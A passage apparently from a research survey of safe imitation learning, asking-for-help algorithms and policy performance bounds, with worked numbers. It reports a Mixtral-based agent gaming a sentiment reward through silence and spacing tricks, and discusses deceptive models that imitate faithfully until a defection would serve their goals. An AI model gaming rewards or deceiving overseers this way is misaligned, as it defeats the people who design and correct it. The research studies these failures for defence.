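Limiting the queries is necessary because an imitator that always asked would copy the demonstrator perfectly and save nobody any work. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. Theorem 1 states

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\le s,\qquad s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

This makes queries rarer over time but doesn't cap their total number. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of $\theta_t^3$ would be about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and never stop asking. The cube appears because the theorem on Bayesian prediction bounds the sum of *squared* disagreements on the data the learner sees, and the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability $\theta$, which adds another factor of $\theta$.

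Low disagreement is useful only if the remaining models include one that is right. Theorem 2 states that the true model, with starting weight $w$, stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. When the data come from the true model, the inverse of its weight does not rise on average, as Cohen notes in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the online post that introduced the work. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a $1/K$ chance of ever reaching $K$ times its starting value. The true model can leave the top set only if its weight falls below $\alpha$, which means the inverse has risen by a factor of more than $w/\alpha$, and the chance of this is at most $\alpha/w$.

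Theorem 5 uses both results to bound the probability of a bad event. Let $B$ be any event in the first $t$ steps, $p$ its probability when the demonstrator acts throughout, and $E$ the event that the true model never leaves the top set. Then

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B\cap E)\;\le\;\frac{t^2s}{\Big(\ln\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\big(1+\frac{(t^2s)^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^3}$$

The bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but only about as fast as $1/(\ln\frac1p)^3$. Each step can multiply the probability of $B$ by up to $1+\theta$, and Theorem 1 limits $\theta$ only on average over all runs. A very rare event might happen only in runs where the imitator queries far more than usual, and these runs can be more unusual the rarer the event is.

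### The bounds in numbers

The restaurant example has 17 actions, counting "do nothing". With equal prior weights,

$$s=17\times10^{42}\times(24\times531{,}441+12)\approx2.2\times10^{50}$$

This limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities, but that sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. Theorem 1 is therefore uninformative for any run shorter than $2\times10^{50}$ steps. Theorem 2 is much more informative, bounding the chance of ever losing the true model by $10^{-14}\times531{,}441\approx5.3\times10^{-9}$.

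For Theorem 5, $t^2s$ is about $2.3\times10^{59}$, so the bound falls below 1 only if the expression in the large brackets exceeds the cube root of that number, about $6.2\times10^{19}$. This requires $p$ to be below roughly $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. No possible event in the example is that rare. Each step multiplies the probability of a history by at least 1/16 for the request and 1/81 for the answer, so even the least likely complete history has a probability of at least about $e^{-235{,}000}$.

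The guarantee is therefore useful only for events the demonstrator would never cause, such as sending client 2 to a restaurant without a star. Cohen and colleagues point out that a demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing something, and that a method built around a bounded loss ignores this. But the result for such events already follows from the minimum rule and Theorem 2, without Theorem 5.

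A cruder argument gives a better bound at this length. Since $\theta$ is at most 1, each step at most doubles the probability of $B$, so 32,768 steps multiply it by at most about $e^{22{,}700}$. This bound is far too large to be useful, but Theorem 5 improves on it only after more than $10^{50}$ steps. The factor $1+\theta$ is also often larger than necessary. In the table above, it allows a ratio of 1.63 between the imitator's probability and the agent's, while the largest actual ratio is 1.30. When $\theta=1$, the demonstrator makes the choice and the true ratio is 1.

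The imitator therefore performed far better than these bounds guarantee. The paper leaves open whether the dependence on $\alpha^{-3}$ can be improved. In the online discussion, Cohen was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

Pre-training would also help, because it replaces the prior in the theorems with the weights after the demonstrator has acted for a while. By step 1000 of the printed run, the true model's weight was at least about 0.2. With that weight as the prior and $\alpha=0.002$, the chance of losing the true model is at most 1%, and $s$ falls to about $3\times10^{11}$, which is still almost ten million times the number of steps in the run.

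### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems require realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is on the list of models. Suppose a client never wants vegetarian options, but every model on the list assigns at least a one-third probability to asking for them. Once the client's other tastes are clear, the imitator will ask for vegetarian options on about a third of the requests and never query the client, because the remaining models agree. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too, but they don't prove this.

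Someone also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. The paper recommends a value a few orders of magnitude below $w$ but gives no general method for estimating it. Setting $\alpha$ too low makes the imitator query for longer, but setting it too high can be much worse. A commenter on Cohen's post gave an example with $10^{10}$ equally weighted models and $\alpha=10^{-4}$. The top set then holds only 10,000 models, so the true one is probably missing. If the wrong models all imitate the demonstrator perfectly until the same moment and then choose the same catastrophic action, the imitator takes that action without asking. With $\alpha$ below $10^{-10}$, all the models are in the top set and the true one's disagreement forces a query. Cohen confirmed that a small enough $\alpha$ can make the probability that the true model stays in the top set as high as desired.

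The commenter's models represent the problem that Cohen's post set out to solve. Training might select a model with goals of its own, which predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve those goals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that defending against such models could take an enormous number of queries. In his example, with $N$ models and $N$ decisions, one model disagrees with all the others at each decision. Usually that model is wrong, but at one decision it is the only one that is right, and all the others recommend a catastrophe. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to query at every one, and the number of queries grows like $1/w$. For a realistic demonstrator, Christiano thought $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

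Cohen agreed about the example and said that his own bound was even worse. But he expected real data to eliminate at least half of the competing models at the first observation. He thought the number of queries would eventually depend on the ratio of the deceptive models' weight to the true model's. Christiano thought this ratio could well be $2^{100}$ or more. Cohen guessed that the true model is simpler than its deceptive rivals, since a deceptive model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. The choice of prior could settle this, but neither of them had a proof.

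If the list contains every program that runs in linear time, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, the imitator is computable in principle, but not in any practical amount of time. The restaurant example is easy because the 12 unknown numbers can be learned separately. Comparing several neural networks would be a natural approximation, but, as with EnsembleDAgger, the networks may share the same mistakes. Cohen agreed when a commenter raised this, and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

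Theorem 5 also requires a condition the paper calls fairness. An action must have the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and the demonstrator must not behave differently because of who made the earlier choices. The condition fails if a client leaves on discovering that a machine picked the restaurant, if a travel agent's judgement gets worse because she now handles only 4% of the requests, or if a query causes a delay that matters to the client. Cohen and colleagues argue that events cannot unfold similarly if the environment treats identical actions differently.

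### Keeping a trained system close to an imitator

The pessimistic imitator, as its authors later called it, may have another use. Reinforcement learning can produce a system that outperforms its demonstrators, but the system will also exploit mistakes in its reward. A common countermeasure is to keep the system close to a trusted "base policy" $\beta$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

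$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

The formula applies to both single actions and sequences of actions, and it gives the divergence in nats. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and infinite when $\pi$ might do something that $\beta$ never does. A policy needs a budget of $\ln(1/p)$ nats to make an event certain when its probability under $\beta$ is $p$. Ten nats are enough to make a 1-in-22,026 event certain.

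For language models, the base policy is usually a model trained to predict human text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system that stays close to such a predictor may not stay close to the humans the predictor learned from. Training makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{predictor})$ small, because a good predictor gives reasonable probability to whatever the demonstrator does. But the predictor can also give some probability to things the demonstrator would never do, so the divergence that matters here, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{predictor}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$, can still be large. If the demonstrator never presses a button and the predictor presses it one time in a thousand, a system that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from the predictor and infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

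Client 2's Michelin star shows how a system could exploit this. At step 1000, an ordinary Bayesian imitator gives a probability of about $6\times10^{-9}$ to a restaurant without a star, so choosing one incurs a penalty of about 19 nats. Now suppose the imitator treats every past choice, including its own, as the demonstrator's, as a language model does when it continues a transcript. A single starless restaurant then rules out the hypothesis that the client always gets a star. The next one has a probability of 1/3 and incurs a penalty of only 1.1 nats, so after one large penalty the system can keep misbehaving with only small ones.

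Their main theorem is a similar result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable model and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. For each program that models the demonstrator, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event $E$ happens, and then pursues reward. If the second program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, it starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Their predictions are identical until $E$ happens, so data from before then cannot change this ratio. When $E$ does happen, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. Switching to that behaviour therefore adds at most $\Delta\ln2$ nats to a system's KL divergence from the imitator.

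The extra length $\Delta$ covers a description of the reward, a description of $E$, a number that sets the target level of reward, and a small constant. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, for example, the switch would add at most 69 nats over the rest of the system's life. More training data helps only by using up simple events, so that the simplest new event takes longer to describe. The paper proves that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The proof uses the passage of time as a source of new events. Step one trillion, for example, is new when it arrives, however much data came before, and takes only a few words to describe.

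This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour and the system can find that behaviour and wait for $E$. The paper argues that both conditions are plausible for a very capable system whose designers got its reward slightly wrong.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. A separate sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the base policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and could distribute this budget in any way across the conversation.

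With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, more turns fit in the conversation, which raised the total reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to make room for more turns. It used most of its budget early, and once the transcript contained several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success.

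Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget left the share of empty replies about the same at 10 nats and raised it at 20. The average number of nats per token is therefore a poor guide to how far a system has drifted, since 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 per token. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7%.

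The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, but they are guessing about the training data and did not measure it. The experiment also covers only one base model and one artificial reward, and leaves out a 10-nat run that learned to collect much less reward. It supports the claim that a system can push a predictor into simple, repetitive behaviour with only a small KL divergence. The researchers acknowledge that it does not test whether reward-seeking is simple enough to need only a small divergence too.

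### Replacing the average with the minimum

Using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy removes the problem in theory. As long as the top set contains the true model, the imitator's probability $m(a)$ is never higher than the demonstrator's. Lowering the probabilities in $\beta$ can only raise the divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$$

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. A policy that sometimes sends client 2 to a restaurant without a star now has infinite KL divergence from the imitator. The guarantee is weaker for things the demonstrator does rarely. An event that happens once in 22,026 conversations can still become certain with a budget of 10 nats, just as it could if the base policy were the demonstrator.

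The drawback is that the system sometimes cannot act. For client 2 at step 1000, the minimum probabilities add up to 0.37, so a policy that never asks for help uses at least $\ln(1/0.37)\approx1$ nat of its budget on this one request. Many such requests would exhaust any fixed budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the system decline to choose, ideally with a person available to take over. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass human performance.

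They did not test this version because they had no practical way to build the imitator. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but where catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that the ensemble includes every hypothesis that matters. A single missing hypothesis can break the guarantee, because the minimum protects against an action only if some model in the set gives it a low probability.

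Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more broadly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six arguments to the contrary, including that a model might behave well in training only to deceive its developers. An undated post, *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, also favours imitation, provided the model keeps acting as the person it imitates would in new circumstances and over long periods.

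## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that starts with no knowledge and gets only one attempt has no safe way to find out which actions are safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which before acting. An agent that avoids unknown actions may never get the high reward.

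Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, either because the environment restarts or because every state can be reached from every other. Judging the agent only on the states it has reached also avoids the problem, though less obviously. An agent permanently stuck where all actions are equally bad is then judged to be acting optimally there.

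Plaut and colleagues let the agent query a mentor, and they measure the agent's performance by its regret. This is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each runs for $T$ steps from the same starting state. If rewards are 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the mentor goes to Heaven while the agent goes to Hell, the regret is $T-1$.

### The chance of surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had started with a simpler goal, which was to avoid catastrophe and ignore reward. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. In round $t$ the agent sees a state $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or queries the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened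 yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of getting through all the rounds, and the regret is

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

A payoff of 0.999 in every round gives only a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, so the total regret has to approach zero as $T$ grows. The algorithm knows $T$ in advance and is more careful when the run is longer, so the agent does not have to get safer during a run. The number of queries must also be sublinear in $T$, meaning the fraction of rounds with a query approaches zero.

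The agent never observes the payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a bend finds out whether there was a crash, but not whether the risk was 1% or 10%. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to states it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For some constant $L$ and any two states $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

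The first term is the chance that the agent avoids catastrophe in $x$ if it does what the mentor would do there. The second is the chance that the agent, still in $x$, avoids catastrophe if it copies what the mentor would do in $x'$. With $L=1$ and states 0.001 apart, copying changes the chance by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Why a few queries are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, the problem is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries has a worst-case regret that approaches 1 as $T$ grows. A regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is certain not to. This remains true if the states are random points between 0 and 1 that the agent knows in advance.

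The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is also safe at the edges, but its payoff falls to $1-L/(2f)$ in the middle, which is as low as local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the coin flips can be independent, so a query in one section reveals nothing about the others. With $g$ queries, the agent has to guess in at least $f-g$ sections, and it guesses wrong half the time.

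With too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them, and with too many, the dips are too shallow to matter. If $f=T$ and $L=1$, an agent that is wrong in every round still survives with probability at least about 0.61. The proof uses $f=\sqrt{gT}$ sections, which lies between $g$ and $T$. For a million rounds and 100 queries, that makes 10,000 sections. With $L=1$, each wrong action then lowers the chance of surviving that round by 0.000025 on average. The agent makes about 495,000 wrong choices, so its chance of surviving every round is about $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million.

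### Following a learner except in unfamiliar states

In this example, the mentor's policy can switch between the two actions thousands of times, and the maximum number of switches grows with $T$. The positive result rules out such policies by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of states on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The rules "brake if the gap is shorter than $c$", for different values of $c$, have a VC dimension of 1 because no rule brakes for the longer of two gaps but not the shorter. The theorem requires $d$ to be finite and the states to be somewhat random, meaning that for some $\sigma>0$, the probability of any set of states is at most $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution.

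Alternatively, an adversary can choose every state if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when the learner hears the right answer after each guess. The braking rules do not meet this stricter condition, because the adversary can always pick a gap longer than any known to require braking and shorter than any known not to.

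The algorithm has two parts. The first is a default learner based on Hedge, a standard method that gives each candidate policy a weight and picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. In randomly chosen rounds, the learner queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong answer.

The second part checks the action that the learner proposes. It searches a store of earlier answers for the state nearest to the current one in which the mentor took that action. If the distance between the two states is greater than a threshold $\epsilon$, the agent queries the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. For example, if the learner proposes driving through an amber light, the car compares its current state only with states where the mentor drove on, and ignores similar states where the mentor braked.

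Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake. The distance check lets the agent act without asking only if the mentor took the same action in some state at most $\epsilon$ away, so a mistake raises the chance of catastrophe in that round by at most $L\epsilon$. The expected regret is therefore at most $ML\epsilon$, where $M$ is the average number of mistakes, which the learner keeps small.

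In the 2025 version, $\epsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With $n=1$, the number of mistakes grows roughly as $T^{1/4}$ while the risk from each falls as $T^{-1/2}$, so the total risk falls as $T^{-1/4}$. The number of queries stays sublinear because the distance check eventually stops finding unfamiliar states. If the states lie in a bounded region, about $(1/\epsilon)^n$ stored answers for each action are enough to cover it.

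Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's policy were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee this with a sublinear number of queries, even when states are somewhat random and the policy class has finite VC dimension.

### From survival to reward

An agent can avoid irreversible mistakes and still fail at its task, as a parked car avoids crashes but doesn't get anyone home. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues answered this in 2025 with three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

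The first reduction starts with a learner that receives the mentor's answer in every round and makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ rounds. The new agent queries the mentor in about $k$ of the $T$ rounds, chosen at random, and trains the learner only on those. Since these rounds are a random sample, mistakes are equally frequent in the other rounds, so the agent makes at most about $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ mistakes in total. The second reduction adds the distance check so that the agent also avoids catastrophe.

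The third reduction proves that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the sense above also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with no change to the algorithm. This requires local generalization for the environment's transitions as well, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a state at distance $\epsilon$ changes the probability of any set of next states by at most $L\epsilon$.

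A simple argument gives the same bound for this algorithm. Suppose the mentor and the agent start together and face the same chance events, with rewards between 0 and 1. While they are in the same state, each wrong action loses at most one unit of reward immediately, or $M$ in total. Each wrong action also has a chance of at most $L\epsilon$ of sending the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. The chance that this ever happens is at most $ML\epsilon$, and the agent could then lose all $T$ units. So

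$$\text{regret}\;\le\;M+T\cdot ML\epsilon$$

Plaut and colleagues' own proof is more general. It treats the agent's transition probabilities as payoffs in the catastrophe model. This works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so the survival bound holds for every allowed payoff function at once.

In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy and, separately, Maillard and colleagues used outside help to bound regret in such environments. Both results assume a finite number of states, and their bounds grow in proportion to that number, so they are of little use for a car that never sees exactly the same scene twice. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states.

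### The price of dimension

Ignoring constants, the number of queries grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and the regret grows as the same power of $T$ times about $d\log T$. Both are sublinear for every $n$, but nearly linear when $n$ is large.

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Queries in a million steps | Steps until queries fall to 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
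| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |

These figures ignore the constants, so they show how the bound scales and do not predict how often a real agent would ask. The regret bound is worse because the factor $\log T$, which is about 14 for a million steps, raises 32,000 to about 440,000 out of a possible million when $n=1$ and $d=1$.

The agent has to ask so often because it starts with no data. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recorded demonstrations could remove the need to cover the whole space with queries and improve the bounds significantly, but they leave this to future work.

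### Measuring how unfamiliar a state is

The approach depends on how the distance between states is measured. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. These normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps for spots over 3 mm, local generalization may fail when size is represented simply in millimetres, and a better description would place the two X-rays far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or the value of $L$, but it must compute the distance to the nearest stored state exactly. The researchers compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

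The condition on transitions is also stricter than the one on survival. Suppose a driver heading towards a tree steers left if the car is slightly left of centre and right if it is slightly right of centre. Both choices are safe, so local generalization can hold for the chance of a crash. But the two choices lead to different places from starting states that may be only a millimetre apart, so the condition on transitions fails unless $L$ is very large or the state description places those starting states far apart.

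*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a trained agent can tell when it needs help from a mentor. The experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin was somewhere else, and the agent often jumped over it. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels like the test levels.

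Help improved the results even when the agent rarely asked for it, but the agent asked at the wrong times. When it asked because it was uncertain about its next action, it mostly did so after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain. Asking when a trained detector flagged unusual images, or unusual activity inside the agent's network, worked about as well as asking at random.

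Trinh and colleagues then trained two systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than every other method, so the other methods had plenty of room for improvement. The system that received the game images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system that received only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and seemed to ask near ledges instead. The researchers suggest that the agent's features did not represent the coin, since running right had always been enough to find it.

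This experiment shows how a distance check could fail. If the distance is computed from features that leave out the coin, a level with the coin in an unusual place looks familiar, and the agent doesn't ask for help. However, the experiment used a single game that restarts after every failure, and it did not test Plaut and colleagues' algorithm.

### What the mentor has to provide

Low regret is reassuring only to the extent that the mentor is safe. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per step avoids catastrophe for a million steps with probability 0.37. Over those steps, an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe therefore has a regret of just 0.37. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

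The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which is practical for a surgeon supervising a robot but not for a remote operator whose answer arrives after the car has reached the junction. And the mentor must always give the same answer in the same state. The travel agent from the restaurant example would fail this condition because she answered partly at random, though an imitator that asks for help when its models disagree can copy her.

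The assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to the known class is a form of realizability. If it is false, mistakes may never become rare. Over a million steps with $n=1$ and $L=1$, the distance check limits the risk from each mistake to 0.1%. But if the agent is wrong in 1% of those steps, the 10,000 mistakes give a bound of 10 on the total risk, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

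Even when the assumption holds, the 2024 algorithm must first replace the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it. For classes of finite VC dimension, the bound on the length of this list grows exponentially with $d$, and is about $10^{56}$ policies for $d=10$, $n=1$ and a million steps. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because of the computation needed to produce such a list.

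### Learning without a mentor

An agent with no mentor to ask may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent whose policy works well in familiar states. In each round, the agent either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. This setup suits a trading system better than a car on a motorway, where doing nothing is itself dangerous.

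In this setting, unfamiliarity is the distance from a central state where the policy is known to work, and the reward is assumed to change with distance at a rate of at most $L$. The Heaven or Hell problem recurs when every state is far from the center. If the states in a run of $T$ steps are at distance $T$, a single trial could lose about $LT$, while abstaining throughout could forfeit up to $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

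Their algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of about $\ln T$. Closer in, it divides the space into small cells and follows the policy in each one until the results show that doing so is harmful. The agent is therefore allowed to make costly mistakes as long as they are not ruinous. For any fixed distribution of independent states, the regret is sublinear and has order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\cdot P(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T)$$

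again leaving out constants. For $n=1$ and a million rounds, the first term alone is about 1.9 million. Always abstaining would lose at most one million, so at this length the bound doesn't show that the algorithm is any better than doing nothing.

Liaw and Plaut also ran small simulations with one-dimensional states and up to 500,000 rounds. When extreme states were rare, a standard algorithm that explores without caution also did well. When they were fairly common and the policy was harmful there, the standard algorithm had enormous losses, while the cautious algorithm learned where to follow the policy. They did not compare it with another risk-sensitive method because they found none that allowed a fair comparison. They also note that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable, because any fixed loss becomes small compared with $T$ in a long enough run.

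## Bounding a policy's performance when the user's reward is unknown

Asking for help protects people while an agent acts. Another option is to test a finished policy before anyone relies on it. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before the robot lifts anyone, the hospital would want an upper bound on how much worse the robot's policy could be than the best possible one. If that bound is too high, the robot can request more demonstrations. Finding the bound is difficult because "worse" depends on a reward function that nobody has written down.

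Brown and colleagues call this problem high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. It starts from a policy $\pi$, a set of demonstrations $D$, an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and a score $g(\pi,R)$, usually the policy's expected return under reward $R$. The task is to compute a number $\hat g$ from the policy and the demonstrations so that

$$\Pr\big(g(\pi,R^*)\ge \hat g(\pi,D)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

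where $R^*$ is the demonstrator's true reward. The policy can come from anywhere, including a hand-written program.

A similar problem in reinforcement learning is predicting a new policy's return from records of an old one. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that those records include the rewards and that the old policy is typically known. Demonstrations contain neither the rewards nor the demonstrator's policy.

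Demonstrations do not determine the scale of a reward, so the bound also requires fixing that scale. As in Abbeel and Ng, the methods below represent the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, and most fix the norm of the weight vector $w$ at 1.

### The worst reward and the likely rewards

We can bound the policy's loss by assuming the worst about $w$. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature whose discounted total differs most between the policy and the demonstrator. If the demonstrator acts optimally, the policy's loss cannot exceed that difference.

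Brown and Niekum instead consider how well each reward explains the demonstrations. They use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which combines a prior over rewards with the Boltzmann model of the demonstrator's choices:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\pi_R(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_R(a\mid s)$ is the Boltzmann probability of action $a$ if the true reward is $R$.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from this posterior distribution. It repeatedly proposes a small random change to the current reward. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, MCMC accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current reward's. Over a long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

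For each sampled reward $R_i$, the method computes the policy's loss compared with the best policy for that reward, $Z_i=V^*_{R_i}-V^\pi_{R_i}$. It then takes a high quantile of these losses, such as the 95th percentile. In finance this quantile is called the value at risk. With 1,000 samples, Brown and Niekum use the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th to allow for sampling error. Their formula assumes that the samples are independent, but successive MCMC samples are not.

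Both bounds were compared in a simulated motorway task. The only demonstration was 100 steps of a car changing lanes at random without hitting anything.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores cars, changes lanes at random | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

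The worst-case bound is highest for the safe policy because that policy differs from the demonstrator in how often it uses each lane. Collisions take up far fewer steps than driving in a lane, so they hardly affect the largest difference. The value at risk ranks the policies correctly because a reward that depends only on lanes poorly explains a driver who keeps steering around other cars.

### How many demonstrations each bound needs

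Brown and Niekum also compared their bound with one that Syed and Schapire published in 2008, which relies on the demonstrator's average feature totals converging as demonstrations accumulate. On 200 random grids with eight types of terrain, Brown and Niekum's bound, the 95% value at risk, averaged 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. Syed and Schapire's bound was 142.59 with one demonstration and 47.53 with nine, and it would take 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94.

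With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so a bound of 47.53 is too loose to be informative. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it falls below 10 only with at least 204 demonstrations.

However, Syed and Schapire's bound covers every possible set of weights, while the value at risk covers 95% of the posterior probability. If users' rewards vary as the prior assumes, and users choose as the Boltzmann formula predicts, the value-at-risk bound will be right for about 95% of users, but it may be wrong every time for a user with unusual preferences.

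In the experiment, the 95% bound was correct in 98% of the grids. But the simulated demonstrators were optimal, and their rewards came from the same range as the prior. The result confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, so it is weak evidence of how well the bound would work for real users.

### Sampling rewards without solving a decision problem

Each MCMC step requires solving the decision problem again for a new reward, which is quick on a small grid. For an Atari game, Brown and colleagues estimate that one sample would take more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor, so 100,000 samples would take over a century. Their 2020 method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), avoids this by learning from a user's rankings of the demonstrations.

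1. A neural network learns to turn four consecutive game frames into 64 numbers, the features $\phi(s)$. It trains on the demonstrations by predicting which action the player took between two states, what will happen next and how much time separates two states. It also learns to reconstruct the image and to predict which demonstration ranks higher.
2. The method freezes the network except for its last layer, which computes the reward $w^\top\phi(s)$. Only the 64 weights in $w$ remain uncertain.
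3. It adds up the features along each demonstration $\tau$ to get a total $\Phi_\tau$. This happens only once.
4. MCMC then samples weights using the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the rankings, with $w^\top\Phi_\tau$ as the total reward of each demonstration.
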